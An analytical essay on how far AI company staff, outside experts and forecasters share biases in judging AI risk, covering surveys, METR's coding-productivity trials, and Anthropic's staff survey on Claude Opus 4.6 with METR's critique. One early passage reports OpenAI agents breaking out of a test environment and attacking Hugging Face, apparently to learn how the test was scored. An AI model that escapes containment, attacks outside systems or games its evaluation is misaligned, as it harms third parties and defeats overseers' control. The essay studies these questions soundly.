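Staff at competing companies talk to each other a lot. A September 2026 New York Times report, republished by The Irish Times, described employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google discussing AI's dangers in office channels, encrypted chats and private dinners. Some joked that they had lost count of their group chats about AI safety. If employees of all four companies give the same warning, they may therefore be repeating what they heard from each other.

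Social pressure has probably changed direction. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for regulation, told the newspaper that people had long kept quiet because they feared seeming "too alarmist, too extreme". If he is right, staff used to understate their concerns in public. An employee who is not alarmed may now find it harder to say so in a workplace where most people are.

The summit survey led to a dispute about whether memos had influenced the answers. Its clearest result was that 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on the risk that people will use AI to seize power. A commenter objected that widely read memos by prominent people had already urged attendees to prioritise this risk, and that the organisers had put those memos on the reading list. An organiser replied that attendees' votes had soon determined which memos were most visible, and that many people had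 probably answered before reading them. The organisers could check this if they recorded when each person answered and opened the memos. If people who answered before reading any memos were as keen on the topic as those who answered afterwards, the memos did not cause the result, though earlier conversations might have.

A shared gap in reading can also make people too unconcerned about AI risk. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew little more than its name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas. This correlation would appear whether they had overlooked an important argument or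 had considered the subject too implausible to study.

### Facts that only developers hold

In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most of what outsiders know about why the agents did this comes from an investigation that two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, conducted at OpenAI's invitation. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some 700 joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored. Many experts have since cited the incident, but they all depend on the same records to explain the agents' motives, so they could all be wrong in the same way if those records were incomplete.

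Outsiders become too confident when a developer keeps a failed safety test secret, and too worried when it publicises a dramatic result from an artificial test without saying how often the model behaved normally. Even employees may see only part of the evidence. Rosie Campbell, who worked on policy research at OpenAI until 2024, told Reuters that the company had become more siloed before she left. An engineer in one team may know little more than an outsider about another team's safety tests.

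### How estimates differ between groups

The table compares estimates from groups with different jobs and incentives.

| Group | Date | Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34.1% |
| Authors of AI papers | December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI, no deadline | 10% | 18.3% |
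| AI experts in the persuasion tournament | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% | – |
| Superforecasters in the persuasion tournament | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% | – |

Only the last two groups answered the same question at the same time. The safety leaders' question did not mention AI, so their answers could include nuclear war or an engineered disease. They also disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. One respondent did not count any future in which human preferences still have a major influence, and another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. The middle half of their answers ranged from 14% to 50%, and 15% of respondents gave 70% or more.

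Even if the wording had been identical, these gaps would reveal little about bias, because an error that all groups share does not affect the differences between them. The 15-point gap between the medians of safety leaders and paper authors would be the same if the true risk were 25%, 10% or 1%, so it can't show which group is biased or why.

Some people think superforecasters deserve more trust because they have less at stake and better records. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives three reasons to prefer their estimates of catastrophic risk: people with low estimates predicted their peers best in the persuasion tournament, those with high estimates showed signs of pessimism, and a few track records slightly favour generalists. In one study, academics and superforecasters estimated how well social programmes and similar interventions work. Their best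 guesses were equally good, but superforecasters gave better ranges. These are reasons to take superforecasters seriously, but the evidence is thin by the essay's own account. People without a financial stake can also share an error, for example by relying too much on how slowly the world has changed.

Comparisons between industry and academic respondents mostly show small differences. Field asked experts to rate, from 1 to 5, their agreement that people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI. Industry respondents averaged 3.57 and academics 3.27, but with only 18 people in the industry group, chance could easily explain that difference. The ten safety researchers averaged 1.57, which is too far from the others to be due to chance, but most of them came from a single fellowship in Cambridge.

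The Forecasting Research Institute compared answers from the computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy specialists on its panel in 2025. It found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20. The institute considers these numbers similar. The comparisons are not independent, because the same people answered many questions. If they were independent, 32 would be noticeably more than expected by chance. Only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so the comparisons also provide little evidence about staff at the developers that matter most for AI risk.

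Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) made a better comparison in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* by recruiting their industry group from organisations that build frontier models. They also surveyed economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected annual US economic growth of about 2.5%, and forecasts varied much more within groups than between them. If employees exaggerated AI's effects to increase the value of their shares, their growth forecasts should have been higher than those of the other groups.

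This is good evidence against a large bias in staff views on the economy. It is weaker evidence about catastrophic risk, because growth forecasts attract less attention and have much less bearing on whether a company may release its next model. A small gap could also mean that outsiders share the employees' bias, since a professor whose students all hope to join AI companies, for example, may not be neutral.

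The leaders of AI companies do stand out for predicting rapid progress. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI systems would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, while the institute's panel generally expected slower progress. Leaders have a reason to impress investors, but they also see unreleased models. Experts and superforecasters on the panel have both since raised their expectations of AI's impact, so the leaders' inside knowledge may explain some of the original gap.

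### Staff statements in 2026

Developers' staff became much more outspoken in 2026. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. In early September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him, and Samuel Marks, who leads another team there, wrote that employees with more seniority are more concerned. Julie Steele of OpenAI called for companies to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would "kill us all".

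The letter shows that concern extends well beyond a few individuals, but not what share of staff are worried. Some employees may have agreed with it but not signed because they feared for their jobs, and others may never have received it. Signing also does not imply a particular estimate of the risk, since someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could sensibly want the tools to exist.

Each of the four causes could explain Marks's claim about seniority. Senior staff may see more alarming evidence, or feel freer to speak because their careers are secure. They may also have joined when the company was small and attracted mainly people who were already worried, or have spent more years talking to the same colleagues. A company could partly separate these explanations by comparing senior and junior employees who joined in the same year.

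Palisade Research's interviews give more detail than the letter, but from a much narrower group. Palisade does not consider its sample representative. SMARTmania reports that Palisade broadly agrees with Coxon, so it had a reason to look for worried people. The only interviewee from Anthropic is a former employee, Jeffrey Ladish, who founded Palisade. We therefore can't infer from the interviews what most employees of these companies think. They show that some well-informed people are very worried, and why.

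The interviews are stronger evidence when staff describe what they have seen. Some said their companies celebrate employees who build new models more than those who urge caution. Other employees could confirm or deny this, and an outsider could compare promotions in safety teams with those in product teams. A staff member's estimate of the chance of extinction is much harder to check, and working at the company does not necessarily make it more accurate.

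### Testimony against an employer's interest

Courts and historians often give extra weight to statements that harm the person making them. Coxon appealed to a similar idea when he wrote that the warnings were "not a marketing stunt". According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he added that many executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press but express fear in private.

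Speaking out is the strongest evidence of sincere belief when the speaker clearly stands to lose by it. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. A person who didn't believe in the danger would be very unlikely to do this. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares away.

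Belief in a danger is only partial evidence that the danger is real. Suppose 50% of employees would believe in a serious danger if it were real, and 25% would believe in it even if it were not. Suppose also that when speaking out carries no penalty, 80% of believers warn the public, and so do 40% of non-believers, because they enjoy the attention. A randomly chosen employee then has a 60% chance of giving a warning if the danger is real and a 50% chance if it is not, so a warning is only 1.2 times as likely when the danger is real.

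Now suppose that speaking out requires a large personal sacrifice, so that only 8% of believers and 0.4% of non-believers do it. A believer is then 20 times as likely to give a warning as a non-believer, which makes a warning strong evidence of sincerity. A warning is also about 1.8 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not, up from the earlier ratio of 1.2. No sacrifice, however large, could raise this ratio above 2, because sincere employees are only twice as likely to believe in the danger when it is real. If a common misconception had made belief equally likely in both cases, even a warning given at the greatest personal sacrifice would be no evidence of the danger.

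It is also not always clear whose interest a statement harms. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% might frighten Anthropic's investors, but it makes his own team's work look more important. This explanation fits Coxon less well because he had trained models rather than worked on their safety, although he has gained a large audience. When Palisade asked about marketing, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invited viewers to be suspicious because the company pays her.

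Warnings that involve a personal sacrifice therefore deserve more weight than those that don't, mainly as evidence that staff mean what they say. This is a good answer to people who dismiss all such warnings as advertising. But the sacrifice does not make the warnings independent of each other, since many of the people who spoke up in September had already discussed the subject together. One Anthropic employee wrote of Coxon's post, "It's what we've all been saying."

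### METR's trial of coding tools

No one can check whether staff and outside experts share an error about extinction risk, but a randomised trial showed that people in similar positions shared one about programming. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), by Joel Becker, Nate Rush and colleagues at METR, tested whether AI tools helped experienced programmers work faster on software they already knew well.

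The 16 programmers in the trial had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs or adding features, that took about two hours on average. For each task, they first estimated how long it would take with and without AI, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI on it. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. They recorded their screens, reported how long each task took, and earned $150 an hour whether or not they used AI.

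METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result. The table shows every answer as the time needed with AI for a task that would take 100 minutes without it.

| Source | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast before the tasks | 76 |
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Programmers' estimate after the study | 80 |
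| Measured result | 119 |

AI made the programmers slower, although they, the economists and the AI specialists had all expected it to make them much faster. The 95% interval for the measured time is 102 to 139 minutes, and even the lower end is far above the forecasts. Averaging the three groups' forecasts would have given 66 minutes, which is further from the measured time than the programmers' own forecast. An organiser who saw only the forecasts could have reported that all three groups agreed that AI saves time.

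Shared information explains this error better than financial interest, which probably played little part. The programmers' pay did not depend on the result, and the economists had no obvious stake in it. In early 2025, people heard a lot about AI models' high scores on programming tests and about individual programmers who felt much faster. Those tests mostly used self-contained problems, while the trial used large, mature projects with many unwritten rules. METR also thought that AI had less to add because the programmers already knew their projects so well.

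First-hand experience did not correct the error either. After months of working both with and without AI, the programmers still thought it had saved them 20% of their time. O'Donovan and colleagues suggest that people closest to a technology are the most uncertain about it. The programmers were somewhat closer to the truth than the outsiders, but they made the same kind of mistake. They may have judged speed by effort, since waiting for a model and reading its answer can feel easier than writing code. Employees who use a new model every day could misjudge its effect on their work for similar reasons.

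The trial measured only one effect in one group of programmers. It shows that insiders and outsiders can share a large error, but not how often they do, and it provides no direct evidence on whether their estimates of extinction risk are too high or too low.

### What changed in METR's 2026 follow-up

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 programmers, including ten from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. It described the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026). This time AI seemed to save time. Returning programmers took about 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new participants took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

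METR does not trust these figures, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who volunteered. Some programmers now ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

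An experiment can underestimate the time AI saves if programmers withhold tasks that AI would speed up. Suppose a programmer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them but doesn't affect the rest. AI saves her 25% of her time overall. If she withholds three of the tasks that AI would speed up, the experiment measures a saving of only 14%.

METR concluded that AI probably helped programmers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much more. The 2025 slowdown therefore describes older tools and is not a good estimate for current ones. Programmers overestimated AI's help by 39 points in 2025, but it would also be a mistake to keep subtracting 39 points from their reports. If the tools have improved more than people's opinion of them, the corrected estimates would now be too pessimistic.

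### How to separate shared evidence from shared bias

Giving outsiders the same information as staff is the most direct way to find out why the two groups' answers differ. An organiser could take a panel of outside experts, show a random half of them the confidential test results that employees have seen, and ask everyone the same question. Suppose employees put the risk of a serious accident at 20%, outsiders without the results put it at 8%, and outsiders with the results put it at 17%. The test results would explain nine points of the 12-point gap between employees and outsiders without the results. The other three would come from something else, such as incentives or prior beliefs.

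Outside experts would have to choose which files they see, because otherwise the developer could create agreement by showing them only what supports its staff's view. The terms of access also matter, as they do in METR's review of Anthropic. An expert who needs the company's permission to publish, or who hopes to be invited back, shares some of the employees' incentives as well as their information.

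Another approach is to survey people who would benefit from different answers. Staff at two competing developers could each judge both companies' models, using the same test results. Suppose they rate the risk at 11% on average for their own company's model and 19% for the competitor's. Each model counts once in each average, so the gap can't come from an actual difference between the models and probably reflects company loyalty. But this design can't detect a bias that helps the whole industry, because both groups would have it.

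Detecting that kind of bias requires people from outside the industry, such as insurers who would have to pay for accidents or investors who have bet that AI shares will fall. National security specialists also have different interests. In *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, 61% of respondents put the probability of an AI catastrophe at or above their own threshold for continuing to pursue US leadership in AI. The result is notable because many people in that profession want the US to lead, though they also work for institutions that receive more money when threats seem serious.

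Organisers can also directly reduce employees' incentives to slant their answers. AIWI, which supports whistleblowers at AI companies, is running an anonymous survey of staff at six developers. It promises not to rank the companies, so that respondents' answers neither help nor hurt their employer. To measure how much such promises matter, a company could have a random half of its staff answer anonymously to an outside body and the other half answer under their own names. If the anonymous group gave much higher estimates of risk, pressure at work was probably keeping the named answers low.

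Employees usually receive their shares on fixed dates, which creates a natural experiment. If their survey answers changed sharply just after they became free to leave with their shares, money would be a likely cause, because their knowledge of AI would hardly have changed in a few weeks. Surveying people from before their first job offer until after they have left the company would also help to separate the job's effect on their opinions from the opinions they already held.

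Survey organisers can test how reading influences experts' views by randomly assigning what each person reads. Field gave each respondent one of four texts, three warning about technology and one an ordinary news article, and asked for their views before and after. A larger study could include strong arguments on both sides and question people again some months later. If developers' staff and outside experts changed their views by the same amount after reading the same argument, they probably hadn't considered it properly before, and their earlier agreement should count for less.

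None of these designs can detect an error that all respondents share, whatever their job, reading or access. In METR's trial, economists with no stake in AI made even less accurate forecasts than the programmers, and only timing the work revealed the mistake. Survey organisers should therefore include some questions that a trial can answer within months, and check whether staff and outside experts are wrong in the same direction.

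## Staff surveys as evidence in developers' risk reports

When Anthropic had to decide in February 2026 whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do a junior researcher's job, it relied mainly on the opinions of 16 employees. METR later reviewed the survey and published its findings, so outsiders can see in detail how Anthropic used staff opinions to reach a conclusion about catastrophic risk.

### Why Anthropic turned to its staff

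Anthropic's safety policy tied precautions to capability thresholds. A model crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". The company would then have to identify the most pressing risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. It feared that models able to do research could speed up AI progress so much that its risk assessment methods would stop working.

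A model that fails automated tests of short research tasks can't replace a researcher, but one that passes may still be unable to, because the job also involves setting priorities and keeping a project going for weeks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model had saturated most of the tests, meaning that it scored too high for them to rule anything out. In one task, it had to make a piece of code run faster. A 300-fold speed-up represented 40 hours of expert work, and Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental scaffold (software that lets a model use tools and organise its work).

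Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from the same month, gives a score of 0.613 on a set of small research projects, just above the threshold of 0.6. The designer of those tests set the threshold by judgement, so even the automated evidence depended partly on an employee's opinion.

Anthropic wrote that its decision rested "primarily" on the staff survey. It called the case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model" and expected models to cross it soon. As a precaution, it prepared the report on the risk of sabotage by the model that its policy required above the threshold. A wrong survey result would therefore have done less harm than if Anthropic had used the survey to justify skipping the report.

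### The survey of 16 employees

The survey asked whether there was a greater than 50% chance that better scaffolding and tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher (L4 at Anthropic) within three months. Earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users of Claude. This time Anthropic included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles, because heavy users' work may be unusually easy to automate. But it acknowledged that people who use a model less also know less about what it can do.

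Anthropic set no pass mark in advance, saying only that a model above the threshold should get many positive answers from staff in most areas of its work. For the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, it had required most respondents to think that the model couldn't automate a junior researcher's job, and most to report that it made them less than three times as productive. That rule was lenient, since a model could pass even if 40% of staff thought it could replace a junior colleague. But outsiders could check whether Anthropic had followed it.

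At first, 11 of the 16 respondents said that a replacement was unlikely within three months, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible. Several of these last five had given other answers that seemed to conflict with that view. For example, some doubted that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It gave the final result as 0 out of 16.

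The system card includes the first answers, but the table in the risk report includes only the statement that "none of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined". Someone who read only the risk report would not learn that almost a third of the respondents had originally disagreed. Under the old rule for Opus 4.5, the new model would have passed on the first answers alone, because 11 of 16 is a majority and the median respondent reported being twice as productive, so Anthropic could have published the split result and argued that it was good enough.

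Staff also said that the model had enough "raw power" for much of the work but couldn't manage an ambiguous week-long task by itself, often missed simple solutions and struggled to change a plan when it received new information. These comments are more useful than the vote in one respect, because Anthropic can test each one. For instance, it could change the requirements halfway through a task and measure how often the model adapts.

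### METR's objections

METR began its official review in March 2026. It published two versions of its assessment, one of the risk report as it stood in late April and one anticipating Anthropic's corrections. The table lists the objections to the survey, with METR's severity ratings. A "significant" issue creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim without overturning the main conclusion.

| Objection | Severity | Remedy METR suggested |
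|---|---|---|
| The lowest answer was "below 50%" | Significant | Add an option such as "below 1%", or accept any percentage |
| Staff may judge AI's effect on their work badly | Significant | Report other evidence as well |
| A missing answer counted as a negative one | Significant | Report 15 negative answers and one missing |
| The wording may have encouraged low answers | Minor | Use neutral wording |
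| Anthropic questioned only those who implied high risk | Minor | – |
| There were only 16 responses | Minor | Survey more people |

The answer options are the most serious problem, because a larger sample would not fix them. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the answers fit any probability from 0% to 50%. An employee who thinks there is a 1% chance that the model could replace a junior researcher would choose the same lowest option as one who thinks there is a 45% chance. Anthropic used the answers to support the claim that the risk of catastrophe was "very low".

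Anthropic titled the questionnaire "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and told respondents at the start that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether stricter safeguards applied. The crucial question was in a table of capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months, so respondents could easily infer which answer Anthropic expected. METR considered it reasonable to mention the purpose but thought that the title, the introduction and the table label could all have led people to understate the model's abilities. There was no second version of the questionnaire to compare against, so the size of any such effect can't be measured.

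The selective follow-up probably had a smaller effect than it might seem. Suppose 30 of 100 employees believe that the model could replace a junior colleague, and each employee has a 10% chance of misreading the question and giving the opposite answer. The survey records 34 positive answers, 27 correct and 7 mistaken. If the organiser questions only these 34 people, the 7 mistakes are removed and 27 positive answers remain, which is slightly too low but closer to 30 than the original 34. Questioning everyone would give 30.

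The larger danger is that respondents feel pressured to change their answers. If a third of the 27 did so when a colleague asked whether they had really meant what they said, only 18 positive answers would be left. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it received only summaries of the conversations.

One of the five never directly answered the question again. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the answer as negative. Anthropic may well have understood the person correctly, but it should have reported the answer as missing. METR's May 2026 summary says that Anthropic miscounted the response. METR also noticed that the survey asked about "modest" improvements to scaffolding, but the risk report left out that word and so slightly overstated the result.

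Sixteen people are too few to show what the rest of the staff thought. If they had been a random sample, the original five positive answers would be consistent with anything from 11% to 59% of technical staff holding that view. Even if all 15 final answers were negative, up to 18% of staff could disagree. (Both figures use 95% confidence limits.)

METR's doubts about calibration come partly from its trial of coding tools, in which programmers thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. If Anthropic's staff made the same mistake, they overrated Opus 4.6, and it was even further from replacing a researcher than they thought. But the survey also asked them to predict what the model could be made to do with three months of engineering, and some of them had not used it for long. METR was especially sceptical of these predictions, and people's experience gives them little reason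 to guess too high rather than too low.

METR had two further objections to inferring risk from the survey, which would stand even if employees answered accurately about replacing an L4 researcher. It argued that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could do a whole job. For example, models might write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction. It also wanted Anthropic to justify the assumption that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, such as weapons development.

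### How independent METR's agreement was

Despite these criticisms, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It had its own tests of the model, and by then the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of research. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original risk report.

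METR's agreement therefore supports Anthropic's conclusion much more than it supports the survey. The employees answered in or before February, while METR could also look at what happened afterwards. METR's tests did not depend on the employees' opinions and could have contradicted them. However, they may share a weakness with Anthropic's automated tests, because both consisted largely of software tasks that may differ from real research in similar ways. The absence of reports from the public is another useful check, but it is weaker evidence of what Anthropic's engineers could have achieved with private tools.

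Some of METR's evidence came from Anthropic, which supplied the survey questions, an internal review, examples of the model's mistakes and some results of its monitoring. METR thought this material was meaningful additional evidence of low risk, but not enough without outside evidence. If Anthropic had unintentionally chosen unrepresentative examples, both organisations could have made the same mistake.

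METR and Anthropic had a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic reviewed the text before publication, mainly to remove sensitive information, though it removed nothing. Because the review process was still a pilot, Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication. It let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so a veto would at least have been noticeable.

A developer's veto over publication can distort the public record even if every published review is honest. Suppose reviewers severely criticise 40 of 100 risk reports and approve the other 60, and developers block half of the critical reviews. Then 60 of the 80 published reviews, or 75%, would be favourable, although reviewers approved only 60% of the reports. METR's review is reassuring on this point because Anthropic allowed METR to publish its view that the evidence was inadequate. But a reviewer who knows about the veto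 may soften its criticism in advance, and readers can't tell from the published text whether that happened. METR says it wants future agreements to cover only redactions.

METR obtained better terms in a separate exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The four developers let it test internal models and see non-public evidence about how well they could control AI agents. According to METR's own announcement (2026), the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. For OpenAI and Google, this is stronger evidence than another survey like Anthropic's would be, because METR ran tests itself. In the same months, METR surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers about their use of AI tools at work, more than twenty times as many people as answered Anthropic's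 questionnaire.

### A fourfold increase in productivity

Anthropic's next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, raised a different problem. The company reported that staff were about four times as productive with it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objected that no one outside the company could tell what this meant, since Anthropic had published hardly any details of the survey. The post distinguishes four things that "productivity uplift" could refer to:

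- how much faster all employees would have to work, without AI, to be equally useful
- how many times more employees the company would need without AI
- how much longer the same week's work would have taken without AI
- what share of the work AI does

The time AI saves a person and the value it adds to their work can differ greatly. Suppose an engineer spends 30 hours a week on work that AI doesn't speed up, and 10 hours using AI to build charts that would have taken her 130 hours by hand. Without AI, the same week's work would have taken 160 hours, four times as long. But she would never have spent 130 hours on those charts. If they are worth as much to the company as 20 hours of her ordinary work, her 40-hour week produces the equivalent of 50 hours, so AI makes her only 1.25 times as productive.

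Redwood's author guessed, with low confidence, that the true figure was about 1.55, in the sense of employees working faster. The author thought well-informed Anthropic employees would also put it closer to 1.5 than to 4. If it really were 4, the author would expect AI to automate coding in about 1.3 years instead of four years.

The choice of meaning matters because Anthropic's policy treats a doubling of the pace of AI progress as a warning threshold. Redwood estimates the pace with a simple model. If employees work *L* times as fast but have the same computing power for experiments, research goes *L*ᵃ times as fast, where *a* is about 0.55. Research produces about two thirds of AI progress, and larger training runs produce the rest, so overall progress speeds up by

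(2/3) × *L*ᵃ + 1/3

The exponent *a* is uncertain. Redwood considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible too, and the table shows how much that changes the answer.

| Exponent *a* | Pace of progress if *L* = 1.55 | Pace of progress if *L* = 4 | *L* needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.7 |

Progress stays far below the threshold whatever the exponent if *L* is 1.55, but could fall on either side if *L* is 4. Anthropic stated that doubling the pace would require roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about 40, which is well above every figure in the last column. Its statement might still be correct if the survey measured something other than *L*, such as the time the same work would have taken by hand. Redwood asked Anthropic to publish the survey question, say how long people had spent on it, and explain its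 own model of how uplift affects progress.

METR recommended surveying a larger sample, while Redwood's author would rather hear from employees who understand the different kinds of uplift than from an unbiased selection of staff. A representative sample is better for finding out what Anthropic's staff believe, but a few people who have thought carefully about how much AI speeds up research may be more helpful for estimating the speedup than many who have not. A survey can serve both purposes if it includes a random sample and checks how well each respondent understands the question.

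The two questions may also be biased in opposite directions. The wording of the Opus 4.6 survey could have led people to underrate the model, whereas employees who report their own productivity may overestimate it, as the programmers in METR's trial did. Someone who combined the answers could then conclude that AI makes staff several times as productive but is nowhere near able to replace a junior colleague. That might be true, or it might only be a result of the different biases.

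### Changes by August 2026

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report used staff opinion differently. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on his blog thezvi, that substantial numbers of engineers now thought AI could replace junior employees within several months. In February, Anthropic had treated many such answers as a sign that a model had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. In August it instead asked whether AI could replace its entire research staff, including senior people, and whether AI had doubled the pace of progress, and it answered no to both.

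Mowshowitz considers the new wording harder to follow but acceptable, though he thinks companies should change thresholds much less readily than they do. Asking about the whole research staff makes sense, because replacing a few junior employees might not speed up progress much. But the change makes the trend harder to see. If Anthropic had repeated the February question word for word, readers could have compared the answers for Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5, a later model.

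The report also introduced CoBench, which tests whether a model can find the root causes of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Anthropic left out problems that Mythos Preview could solve reliably. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%.

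This improves on asking people for their impressions, because each problem has a known answer. But the 85% mark is still a judgement, and diagnosing a past problem is only one part of research. A model could reach 85% and still be poor at choosing what to work on, which was one of the gaps staff described in February. The scores also don't rise steadily from one model to the next. Mythos Preview scored higher than Mythos 5, even though leaving out problems that Mythos Preview solved reliably should have lowered its score more.

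Other parts of the report relied on very few people. According to Mowshowitz, the estimate that AI had sped up robotics research by 10% came from a single interviewee. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic believed AI had made its own research significantly faster, but not twice as fast. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) also mentions signs of acceleration and says the company raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" after recent cybersecurity incidents.

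Anthropic also reports that its engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in the baseline period, but its *When AI builds itself* (2026) calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Line counts don't depend on anyone's memory or opinion, but, like uplift under some definitions, they go up when employees use AI for extra work of little value.

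The August report had less outside scrutiny than the February section on automated research. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an external review but had not done so. The report did include a review written by Claude, which raised some of the same concerns as Mowshowitz, but a model that Anthropic trained can't replace a reviewer with its own tests and sources.

### An index rated by Claude

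In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic noted that its own models had made the ratings, so the index avoids employees' biases but could reflect the models' biases.

The low starting figure is some evidence that the rating model was not generally lenient. A model that correctly recognised all the work Claude led, but also wrongly credited Claude with 15% of the work people led, would have produced an index of at least 15% in February, when the actual index was under 1%. If the same model rated both months in the same way, most of the increase probably reflects a change in the work or in the records of it.

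Two other problems could still exaggerate the increase. A newer rating model might apply a looser standard for what counts as leading, and Claude might have begun to write more of the project records, which could make its role look larger. Anthropic could test for both by having people rate a random sample of projects from each month without seeing the model's ratings. It could also have one fixed model rate the February and August projects in mixed order. If the people's ratings rose from 1% to 12% while the model's rose from 1% to 26%, Anthropic could be confident that there was an increase, but not how large it was.

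### The 2025 study of 132 employees

Anthropic had already combined several kinds of evidence in *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025). In August 2025 it surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 transcripts from February and August of that year of staff using Claude Code, its programming tool. It also published the survey questions.

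The respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work and were 50% more productive as a result. They gave figures of 28% and 20% for a year earlier. More than half thought they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. The transcripts showed a similar trend towards heavier use. Between February and August, the average longest run of actions that Claude took without human input rose from 9.8 to 21.2, and human messages per session fell from an average of 6.2 to 4.1.

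The survey and the interviews could easily be wrong for the same reasons. The interviewees were the first 53 survey respondents to reply, so anyone missing from the survey was also missing from the interviews. Anthropic collected 68 survey responses through posts on internal channels and 64 by messaging 207 people directly, so more than two thirds of those it messaged did not reply. People who like Claude, or have strong opinions about it, may have been more willing to take part. The answers were not anonymous, and all respondents worked for the company that sells Claude. The interviews help explain the survey answers but add little evidence that those answers are correct.

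Anthropic could check part of this selection problem by using data it already has to compare the people who answered a public post with those who answered a personal message, since the first group volunteered more freely. If the first group reported an 80% productivity gain and the second reported 20%, enthusiasm for Claude would have affected who responded. Similar answers from both groups would be mildly reassuring, but Anthropic still wouldn't know how the 143 people who ignored the message would have answered.

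Unlike survey answers, the transcripts don't depend on what people remember or want to admit, so they are good evidence that staff gave Claude longer and more independent tasks. But Anthropic's sampling shows only changes in the mix of tasks, not in the total amount of work. METR's trial also showed that heavy use doesn't always mean high productivity.

Anthropic also found that its engineers merged 67% more code changes per person per day when they adopted Claude Code, and considered this roughly consistent with the reported gain of 50%. However, respondents estimated that 27% of their work with Claude would not have been done otherwise, including convenient extras such as interactive charts. Such work raises the number of changes and makes people feel productive regardless of its value, so both figures could be too high. The interviews could overstate the gain for the same reason, and the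 transcripts don't measure it.

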